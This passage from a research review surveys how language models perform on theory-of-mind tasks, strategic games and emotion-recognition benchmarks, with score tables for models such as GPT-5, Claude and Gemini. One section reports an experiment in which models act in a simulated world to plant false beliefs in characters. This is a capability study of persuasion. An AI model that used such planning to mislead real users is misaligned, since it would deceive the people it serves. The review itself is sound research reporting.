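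## How well AI systems reason about beliefs and intentions

A model can carry information about a character's belief and still answer wrongly, as Mistral-7B often did about the milk in Noor's pitcher. Researchers therefore also test models' answers and actions. They started with the false belief tests that psychologists give to children, and later added games and planning tasks that require a model to act on what it infers.

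### The dispute over false belief tests

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave several language models written versions of the classic theory-of-mind tests and reported that the best did about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that people had to either credit the models with theory of mind or accept that the tests might not measure it, and he chose the former.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took Kosinski's stories and made small changes that should have changed the answer. Here is one story with its altered version:

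| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| The bag | It holds popcorn, but the label says "chocolate". Sam can't see inside. | It holds popcorn, but the label says "chocolate". The plastic is transparent. |
| What Sam does | She finds the bag and reads the label. | She finds the bag and reads the label. |
| What she should believe is inside | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" | 99% | 95% |

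GPT-3.5 also chose chocolate in versions of the story where Sam couldn't read, where a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and where she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket at 99%, although Mark had moved it himself.

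The answers also depended on details unrelated to minds. When the story about the transparent bag went on to say that Sam was delighted to find a food she loves, GPT-3.5 correctly favoured popcorn. Ullman initially reported a failure here too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. But the failures don't show which part of the reasoning is missing. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent container story step by step. They concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that misses this inference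 could fail Ullman's test even if it reasoned well about beliefs once it knew what people had seen.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues broadened the comparison to five kinds of test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tests and did better on irony and other non-literal language. It also warns that GPT-4 had probably been trained on many of the published tests, so it might have memorised their wording.

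### Newer models on altered stories

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models could have been trained on the originals. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, all reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. All four passed the standard Sally-Anne test, and only Grok-3-mini made errors on the second-order version.

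The models also did well on stories about transparent containers with misleading labels, where Grok-3-mini lost half a mark and the others lost none. Claude earned only half marks on these stories with its reasoning switched off. In a related story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, again without reasoning, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

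The models still did badly on stories about moved objects. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and every other model scored zero. When the object lay on top of the containers instead of inside them, every model scored zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view when he came back.

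De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the scene. Claude may instead have recognised a famous test and given the usual answer. Two questions for each alteration are too few to tell which explanation is right. The questions may also have partly caused the errors, because "the chest" is clearly wrong only if Adu looks around the room before he starts searching.

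A model that expects a false belief can also find one where there is none. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. In some stories the character misses the move, and in others the character's belief is true. The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, changed with the amount of reasoning:

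| Reasoning effort | False belief questions right | True belief questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini attributed false beliefs to almost everyone. Its average score stayed at about 64%, although it would have seemed close to perfect if tested only on false beliefs. A larger reasoning model, o1, did get better at true beliefs with more effort. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also found that reasoning models generally did no better than other models on theory of mind tests. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one test when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, perhaps because it had been generating reasons to pick one of them.

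### Knowing what someone believes and using it

All these tests ask about a belief or about behaviour that follows directly from it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, separated two abilities. Explicit theory of mind means answering a question about a mental state correctly, and applied theory of mind means using the answer to predict or judge what someone does. They wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and kept only those that three human checkers all accepted. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. There are three questions:

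1. Does Mary know about the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
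| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Random guessing about whether Mary acted reasonably would be right about half the time. GPT-4o's 15% accuracy therefore points to a consistent mistake, most likely judging Mary by the facts instead of by what she knew. Children make the same mistake about Little Red Riding Hood. The word "reasonable" may have contributed, since buying mouldy crisps turns out badly. But questions about what Mary will do don't have this ambiguity, and GPT-5 still got more than a third of them wrong.

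Asking a model to think step by step didn't reliably help. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning didn't account for the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

Gu and colleagues got better results when they put a model's own answer about the character's knowledge back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference. At least for Claude, much of the problem was that it didn't consider what the character knew unless asked about it. An assistant with this weakness could correctly say that a user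 doesn't know she has a backup, and still tell her to open it as if she did.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) found the same gap in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters knew in 99% of stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 29%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88% and 39% for the same model, so the size of the gap depends on the method. A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score for behaviour from 29% to 63%, and a little extra training on a related question raised it to 70%.

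These gains weren't consistent. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a related question with its answer, its score for behaviour rose to 66%, but its score for judgement fell from 26% to 14%. The gap also varied between tests, and never exceeded nine percentage points on OpenToM, a set of longer stories. The researchers conclude that ordinary testing understates what these models can do with help, but they don't claim that the models had the necessary knowledge all along.

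### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a broader criticism of theory of mind tests. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to them. Psychologists can test whether a person predicts others correctly because they can assume that the person will use those predictions, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this about a language model.

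They demonstrated the difference with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth one point, a draw nothing and a loss minus one. They measured adaptation by regret:

regret per round = (points from the best possible play − points actually won) / number of rounds.

Against an opponent that always plays rock, someone who always plays paper has a regret of 0, and someone who plays at random has a regret of about 1. Llama-2 70B correctly predicted 97% of its opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97, about the same as random play. Playing the winning reply to each of its predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05.

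Better predictions would not have solved this. When the researchers told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, what its opponent was about to play, its regret was still 0.24. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08 without this information.

A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, did much better. Its regret against fixed opponents was only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of their moves when asked. It could evidently adapt to an opponent without reliably predicting what that opponent would do. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91 against opponents that responded to its moves.

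These results support Riemer and colleagues' claim that a test of prediction can't replace a test of adaptation. But success at their simplest game would be weak evidence of mentalising, because a player can beat an opponent that always plays rock by counting the opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether a system adapts, not whether it represents anyone's mind. To test reasoning about another player's thoughts, researchers need an opponent that also reasons about the player.

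### Two games against opponents that reason

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 model "agents" in two games against such opponents. The agents were repeated runs of a few language models. The people thought they were playing against another person, but every opponent was a computer program.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. Participants played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer tracked how often they worked and accounted for how its own choices would affect their expectations.

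An employee can approach this game in several ways. The simplest is to repeat whatever has paid off, without thinking about the employer. A first-order player estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that. A second-order player also considers what the employer expects the employee to do. The researchers wrote the second-order strategy as

new estimate = old estimate + η × (what the employer did − old estimate) + κ × (what the employee did − what the employer expected).

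The employee estimates the probability that the employer won't inspect. "What the employer did" is 1 for no inspection and 0 for an inspection, and "what the employee did" is 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The numbers η and κ set how strongly the employee reacts to each kind of surprise. If the employee works when the employer expected shirking, the employer will expect more work and inspect less, so the employee's estimate should go up. If κ is zero, the last term disappears and the employee is only a first-order player.

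The researchers fitted each strategy to people's and models' choices, then compared how well the strategies predicted choices. They also repeated the game with three of the language models, asking each to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Player | Payoff | Best-fitting strategy | Payoff when predicting first | Best-fitting strategy when predicting first |
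|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | Second-order | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Second-order | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Repeat what pays | 27.8 | Second-order |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Repeat what pays | 25.1 | First-order |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None beat a fixed rate of working | 22.4 | Second-order |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, and so did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. The other combinations earned significantly less than people.

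A strategy can fit better than its rivals and still be a poor description, so Sohail and colleagues also used the fitted strategies to simulate new games. For people, the simulations reproduced how often they worked and switched, and how much they earned. For GPT-5, the simulations matched the amount of work and the payoff but underestimated switching, which occurred in 43% of simulated rounds and 53% of actual ones. The "repeat what pays" strategy failed badly for DeepSeek. The simulated players worked in 66% of rounds, but DeepSeek worked in only 1% and shirked in the rest.

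Asking the models to predict the employer's choices raised every model's payoff. GPT-4.1 predicted those choices better than chance, but accurate predictions can't be the whole reason for the gains, because DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. The request may have helped partly by getting the models to vary their own choices, since groups that switched more often tended to earn more.

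The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs with three levels of reasoning. A level-0 program follows its own habits, a level-1 program plays to beat a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 program plays to beat a level-1 opponent. The best response is to reason exactly one level deeper than the program. People played 40 rounds against each program, while each model agent faced only one program. The researchers replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour certain words.

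GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. It did better as opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. Asking DeepSeek to predict first made its decline less steep but didn't raise its average score.

The researchers tested whether players had worked out how deeply their opponent reasoned by fitting a formula that updates a player's belief about the opponent's level after each round. By this measure, GPT-5 adapted correctly to all three programs, while people adapted clearly to level 0, partly to level 1 and not to level 2. But the researchers left out the 45% of rounds in which the formula showed no dominant belief, and players who adapted correctly more often did not earn significantly more. The evidence that GPT-5 scored higher is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so by working out its opponent's level.

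The models also had an advantage in this comparison, because their prompts listed the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. GPT-5's lead may partly reflect better records and more time to think. Two games are also too few to establish a general skill. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that larger models and standard reasoning methods don't reliably help.

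### Changing what others believe

An assistant may also need to change someone's beliefs, for example by convincing the user with the missing slides that they still exist. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could do this by acting, without talking to anyone. They gave a model a goal, such as making Liam believe an object is in one room when it is in another. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it could let Liam see the object, send him away and then move it.

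The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, some of which combined up to three goals or involved beliefs about beliefs. Forty people did 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag version. The researchers also wrote a story for each task in which the goal had already come about, and asked the models questions about it. The results for the four stronger models on tasks that involved false beliefs work out as follows:

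| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Of the four models, Gemini was the best at answering questions and the worst at acting, which is the kind of gap that Riemer and colleagues warned about. GPT-5 had no such gap. It achieved 74 goals for which it had got at least one matching question wrong, which Slater and colleagues can't explain. GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than people, who scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

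People and models both did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. But people did about equally well whether the story took place in a hotel, a hospital or a military base, while the stronger models' scores varied more between settings. The setting should not affect the reasoning, so this variation suggests that the models relied partly on associations with particular words. The task was simpler than real life, because the characters always went where the model sent them.

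### Which failures persist

GPT-5 could outplay people at rock-paper-scissors and plan for several beliefs at once, but its successor, GPT-5.1, still had trouble working out what someone else can see. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reported the GPT-5.1 result after testing 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with more than 8,000 items in Chinese and English. The best models answered over 80% correctly, compared with about 50% for models from 2023.

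Models did best on desires, non-literal language and emotions, with most scores between 80% and 95%. Naming the right emotion for a character in a story is easier, however, than reading a real person's feelings. Models did worst on perception, which includes imagining a scene from another person's position. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Scores on beliefs and knowledge fell in between, with large differences between strong and weak models. Questions about second-order beliefs were harder than questions about first-order beliefs.

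The models also did worse on some tasks within their stronger categories. They averaged about 95% on a task about people with different desires, but only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, which is about differences in taste. They averaged about 50% on a new task inspired by the story of the blind men and the elephant, which tests whether a model understands that someone who relies on one sense can get the wrong idea of an object.

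Tong and colleagues compared the models' scores with how well human annotators agreed on each task and with the order in which children master such abilities. They suggest that the models may show Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Human annotators also supplied the correct answers, so a model's score measures how often its answers match those given by people.

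The difficulty with perception is consistent with the failures in tests with transparent containers, where a model also has to work out what someone can see. It may be worse in this test than in ordinary use, because Tong and colleagues told the models to give only the letter of their answer, so the models could not work through a scene in writing. The newest models in these experiments came out in late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may no longer fail in some of these ways.

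## How accurately AI systems read feelings

In Tong and colleagues' tests, models usually picked the emotion that human annotators had chosen for a character in a story. Unlike a real person, a fictional character can't say whether the annotators were right. Any score for reading feelings therefore depends on who decides the right answer. A test's designer can set it in advance, observers can agree on it, or the person can report what they felt.

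These standards can give different answers. In a test about the user with the missing slides, the answer key would probably list "afraid". Observers who saw only her message might choose "calm". She might say she was mostly angry with herself for not making a copy.

### Tests with an answer key

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five existing tests of emotional intelligence. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original studies.

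In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief, based on appraisal theory, in which people feel relieved when something unpleasant ends. A real Alfonso might feel regret if the supervisor had promised him a promotion, but only the most likely reaction counts as correct.

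Two of the five tests are about identifying what someone feels, and the other three are about handling emotions. Alfonso's item comes from one of the two, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding. In the other, the blends version of the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test, the test-taker reads a paragraph describing a person's thoughts, behaviour and bodily reactions and chooses the two emotions that fit best. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these two tests.

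| | Emotion Understanding | Emotion Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 72 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 85 | 87 |
| Copilot 365 | 78 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77 | 87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 90 |
| People | 60 | 67 |

On average, the models scored 18 points higher than people on both tests. The human scores come from 200 Australian students and 180 online workers, who took the tests years earlier. The test items are available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

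ChatGPT-4 could also write new test items, so memorised answers probably aren't the whole explanation. Schlegel and colleagues showed it the original tests with the correct answers and asked for new scenarios. Human raters judged that 88% of the 105 new scenarios were not very similar to any original. Another 467 people found the new tests about as difficult as the old ones.

Written tests tell the reader that someone smiled or that her heart beat faster, but viewers of a film have to notice such cues themselves. In *The next frontier in mindreading?* (2025), Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party. The film stops 45 times for a multiple-choice question about what a character feels, thinks or intends. Gemini averaged 38.5 correct answers over six runs. A sample of 1,230 American students had averaged 33.2, and Gemini's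 individual runs would rank between the 69th and 88th percentiles of that group.

The wrong options in this test represent different mistakes. Gemini made 39 errors. It read too much into a character's mind in 16 of them, read too little in 18 and ignored mental states altogether in 5. The students read too much into characters somewhat more often, but the difference could be due to chance.

Gemini is less likely to have memorised this test, because only licensed researchers can get the materials. When Refoua and colleagues asked it to name the test or list the questions, it couldn't. But six runs of one model are more like one person taking a test six times than six people each taking it once. The total score also combines thoughts, intentions and feelings, so it doesn't measure how well Gemini did on feelings alone.

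Models did much worse when the text gave few emotional clues. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) wrote 432 short texts based on "Split or Steal" and similar dilemmas in business and relationships. They varied what each side chose, whether the character thought the result was fair and who they thought was responsible. The models had to pick one of six emotions, and the correct answers again came from appraisal theory. Gemma 7B got 57.9% right, o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Guessing would get about 17%.

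The models tended to rely on a single clue. If the text said that the character found the result unfair, Gemma rated his anger as high whatever had happened. Information about who was responsible made little difference to any model. Yeo and Jaidka also reversed the task, giving the models the character's emotion and asking what had happened. The models linked both anger and disappointment with being betrayed, and rarely suggested mutual betrayal, although that outcome is also bad for the character.

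These results are a weak guide to current systems because all four models were small. Yeo and Jaidka also give no human score for comparison. Some of the errors may come from the answer key, which allows only one emotion per text. A betrayed player could easily be both angry and disappointed, but if the key lists only anger, a model that answers disappointment is marked wrong.

### Agreement with observers

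Feelings are harder to infer when they depend on what each person knows about the others. In one video, a wife sees a forged medical report and wrongly concludes that her husband is infertile. He realises she believes this and thinks she feels wronged. Later he sees her find the genuine report and thinks she feels disbelief and guilt. To follow his reasoning, a viewer must track what he believes about her beliefs.

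In *AffToM*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test from 258 videos in Chinese and English, mostly clips from short dramas, films and television. AI programs wrote the questions and proposed answers. Four students then checked these against the videos and discarded any that scored poorly, which left 1,922 questions. The answers counted as correct are therefore the ones these few students accepted.

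Some questions are about one person's feelings, preferences, hidden intentions or personality. The "nested" questions are about what one character thinks another feels or believes. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| | One person | Nested | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 52.1 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.5 with subtitles | 76.1 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.3 | 45.0 | 59.2 |
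| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.8 | 37.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after special training | 65.5 | 50.6 | 59.3 |
| People | 90–95, depending on the type of question | 84.6 | 88.8 |

The human scores are approximate because five graduate students answered only 50 questions each, and no two answered the same ones. Like the students who checked the answers, they had a background in computer science, and a more varied group might have agreed with the answer key less often. GPT-5.5 was also at a disadvantage. It received 64 still images from each video, about one every six seconds for a video of average length, so it could easily have missed a brief expression. It had subtitles for the dialogue but no access to the tone of voice. Even so, a gap of almost 28 points on the nested questions is too large to dismiss.

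Hu and colleagues examined the mistakes of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-VL-32B. On questions about the time before a key event, the models' most common mistake was to use information that came later. In one video, a man in a shop puts on a balaclava and picks up a cleaver, and a frightened woman sprays him. The models were asked what he believed she thought of him before she sprayed him. The correct answer was that he believed she saw him as an ordinary shopper, but Qwen3.5-27B answered that he thought she felt threatened, and cited the spray as evidence.

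In other cases the model confused one character's view with another's. A woman discussing her brother's wedding thinks his girlfriend is happy to keep it cheap, but the girlfriend is disappointed. When asked what the sister believes, Qwen3.5-27B gave the girlfriend's real feelings. In both mistakes the model used facts that the character didn't have, much as children do with Little Red Riding Hood.

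According to Hu and colleagues, the models also inferred feelings without enough evidence. When an imperial concubine says through a door that she is unwell, the emperor believes her, according to the answer key. Qwen3.5-27B answered that he suspects her of avoiding him out of guilt. But the model quoted the emperor asking whether she no longer wants to see him, which makes its answer at least plausible. Some errors in a test like this may be reasonable disagreements with four students.

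Training can correct part of the problem. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on about 20,000 similar questions, and its score on nested questions rose by 13 points, almost to GPT-5.5's level. The training included examples of reasoning from a character's viewpoint. Extra rewards for keeping to that viewpoint and supporting claims with evidence added about three of the 13 points. The same programs wrote the training and test questions, so the model may partly have learned the questions' style. It gained five to seven points on other tests of social reasoning.

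Sometimes there is nobody to ask, so agreement among observers is the only possible standard. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (2026) includes a prompt for judging the emotion in a picture, which tells the model to take the viewpoint of the person shown or, if the picture shows nobody, of an imagined observer in the scene. A model that labels an empty landscape "awe" can match the usual human reaction without reading any particular person's feelings.

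### What people say they felt

Empathic accuracy is how closely a guess about someone's feelings matches that person's own report. This is the most relevant standard for an assistant because its user's feelings may not be typical. Two studies that used self-reports seem to reach opposite conclusions.

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students judged the emotions of people filmed telling emotional stories from their own lives. The models received only transcripts, while the students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos with sound. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions.

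In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) took more than 33,000 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word, removed that word and asked 14 models to supply it. The missing words covered 251 emotions. Without examples to learn from, no model supplied the exact word more than 32% of the time.

The researchers also used a more lenient measure. They described each word by ten yes-or-no features, namely whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. An answer counted as correct if all ten matched, so "angry" would do for "furious". GPT-4o's results, in percent, were:

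| What GPT-4o received | Exact word | All ten features |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 31.3 | 38.8 |
| Four random examples as well | 35.0 | 42.2 |
| Four similar examples as well | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| An instruction to think step by step | 31.0 | 38.3 |

The often-quoted ceiling of 40% holds only without examples. The lenient measure is still strict, because an answer that matches on nine features but misses the tenth scores zero. When Shu and colleagues gave partial credit, GPT-4o scored 0.71 without examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.32.

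The results differ mainly because the tasks differ. A reader has to work out roughly how a storyteller felt to match her report, but a model has to predict the exact word the writer typed to succeed on the Reddit posts, so "grateful" is wrong if the writer put "thankful". RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained to fill in missing words, predicted the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o. This suggests that the exact-word score depends a good deal on predicting which words people tend to use.

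Context may matter too, because Oded and colleagues' speakers set out to describe an emotional experience, whereas someone on Reddit might mention a feeling while asking for advice. The amount of text probably doesn't matter. Shu and colleagues had cut long posts into pieces, so they also tested GPT-4o on 1,000 whole posts. The average length rose from 353 to 1,353 words, but accuracy stayed the same. The age of the models doesn't explain much either, because GPT-4, which did well on the transcripts, is older than GPT-4o.

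The two studies also made different comparisons. Oded and colleagues compared the models with people, who may not have been very accurate themselves. Shu and colleagues report no score for people guessing the missing words. If strangers found the exact word only a quarter of the time, GPT-4o's 36% would look impressive.

Shu and colleagues asked three experts on emotion to compare GPT-4o's word with the writer's in 213 posts where the two words had different features. The experts didn't know which was which. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. They found the two equally good in 5 and had no majority in the other 22. All three agreed in only 36% of cases. In the experts' judgement, then, many of GPT-4o's apparent errors described the writer's feelings at least as well as the writer's own word did.

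This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts knew better than the writers. An expert can judge which word suits the text, but only the writer had the feeling, so a plausible guess can still be false. In one post, someone who has just got a film role is afraid because the director doesn't know they lack acting experience. Another person with the same news might be thrilled.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the emotion labels that people and language models gave to texts with the writers' own labels. Neither matched the writers well, but the models almost always did better than the people. This fits both of the other studies, since a model can be better than a stranger at reading feelings from text and still often be wrong.

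### Faces and voices

Models that accept images can do well on posed faces. According to EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o correctly labelled 86% of the photographs in a standard set, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. They mistook fear for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases.

*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o also outscored people on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, but did worse than people when the faces were upside down. It made the same mistakes from one trial to the next, and these differed from people's mistakes. A model can therefore match or beat human scores on ordinary photographs while processing them differently from people.

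In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in *Emotional expressions reconsidered* that facial movements don't map reliably onto emotions. People often don't scowl when they're angry, and may scowl because they're concentrating or in pain. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. Testing a model on posed photographs hides this problem, because each actor tries to make the expected face for an emotion. A model that labelled every pose correctly could still misread people who weren't posing.

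A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose people are angry 10% of the time, and scowl in 30% of angry moments and 5% of other moments. The probability that someone who scowls is angry is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.030 / 0.075 = 0.4.

If a program recognised scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger, 60% of its reports would be wrong. It would also miss the 70% of angry moments in which people don't scowl. Better image recognition would not fix either problem.

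A scowl is still useful evidence because it raises the probability of anger from 10% to 40%. A program can also combine it with information about the situation, as Ong and colleagues did with faces and prizes.

Models recognise emotions poorly when cues are missing. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on recognising emotions from incomplete information. All scored below 50 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 nano scored 26 and 27. Several of the models were small or fast versions of larger ones, so the strongest systems might do better.

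Specialised training helps on some benchmarks. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) describes a model that scored 78.9% on a collection of emotion recognition tests. Most models scored much lower on tasks where a person could show several emotions at once. Commercial models remained competitive on another benchmark even though they used images and text but no sound.

When a model labels the emotion in recorded speech, it can be hard to tell whether it relied on the voice or the words. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) points out that collections of emotional speech differ in how much the words alone reveal about the emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. The recordings range from acted conversations to podcasts and television dialogue. If a speaker shouts "I hate you!", a model could identify the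 anger from a transcript. A better test would use recordings where the voice and words convey different emotions, such as "It's fine" said in a shaking voice.

Oded and colleagues' results suggest that words are often enough to tell what someone feels, since models given only transcripts did as well as people who could see and hear the speaker. But those speakers had agreed to talk about their emotions. The user who writes "It's fine" is trying not to talk about hers, so her voice might reveal more than her words.

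### Differences between cultures and groups

Many of these scores depend on Western ideas of what people feel and how they should react. In a post about their study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel and colleagues note that their tests came from Australia and Switzerland, and that models like ChatGPT-4 are trained mainly on Western text. A model could score highly because its cultural assumptions match those of the answer key, and still misread people from other cultures. For example, the polite way to show disappointment to a manager varies between countries, and a model that had learned only one convention could mistake restraint for contentment.

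There is little evidence on whether models read feelings more accurately in some groups than in others. GPT-4o did better than people on both the original Eyes test and a multiracial version, which is mildly reassuring about how it reads faces, but an average score can hide differences between groups. Refoua and colleagues used a film that portrays social behaviour in a single culture. AffToM includes Chinese and English videos, but most are fiction, in which actors and scriptwriters make feelings clear to an audience.

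Li and colleagues found that human readers identified a writer's emotions more accurately when they were demographically similar to the writer. Giving language models the writer's demographic background improved their accuracy only slightly. An assistant would have to weigh that small gain against the risk of stereotyping. For example, if it assumed that an older man was unlikely to be frightened, it might too readily believe him when he said "It's fine."

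### Feelings over a long conversation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people or characters who weren't talking to the model. The model read or watched finished material, and its answers had no effect on anyone. In an ordinary conversation, the user's feelings change, partly because of what the assistant says. The assistant may frighten her with a careless reply, calm her with news about a backup, or annoy her by asking for the third time how she feels.

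*AttuneBench* (2026) comes closer to this. People talk with a language model over several turns and annotate each turn. The researchers then test how accurately other models infer the person's emotional state, and whether the models that do this well also choose the replies people prefer. The person in the conversation, rather than an outsider, therefore judges what they felt. But the models under test still read a conversation that another model conducted, so they can't ask the person a question or learn from how the person responds to them.

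Researchers still need to measure how well a model follows a real user's feelings during a long conversation with her about a problem of her own. They could ask her to record her feelings privately at intervals, and then compare her records with the model's estimates from the same moments. Privacy would matter because a user who tells the assistant "It's fine" may tell a researcher something else. Her records could still be wrong, since people can misjudge or misname what they feel, and recording a feeling may change it.

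A useful test would give separate scores for the moments when the user's feelings changed, such as when she opened the backup and found her slides. Many moods last a while, so a model that guessed "anxious" at the start and never changed its answer might be right most of the time. The test would also record how confident the model was, because an assistant that can detect its own uncertainty can ask the user how she feels.

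## How AI systems respond to feelings, and whether users feel understood

Even an assistant that knew exactly what a user felt would have to decide how to reply. For example, it might infer that the user with the missing slides is frightened and write, "Your slides are safe. I've opened the backup." An onlooker might find this curt, but it would probably relieve her. Another assistant might write, "I'm so sorry. Losing your slides right before an interview must be awful." This sounds kinder, but it doesn't recover her slides, and a program could write it without inferring anything about her in particular.

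Inferring a user's feeling, writing a reply that observers call empathic and making the user feel understood are different things. Only the user knows whether she felt understood. According to *Feeling heard*, people need a chance to speak and a listener who seems attentive, empathic and respectful. They must also want to be heard. A user who writes "It's fine" when she is afraid may not want that, so an assistant that correctly named her fear could leave her feeling exposed.

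The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

### Replies that observers like

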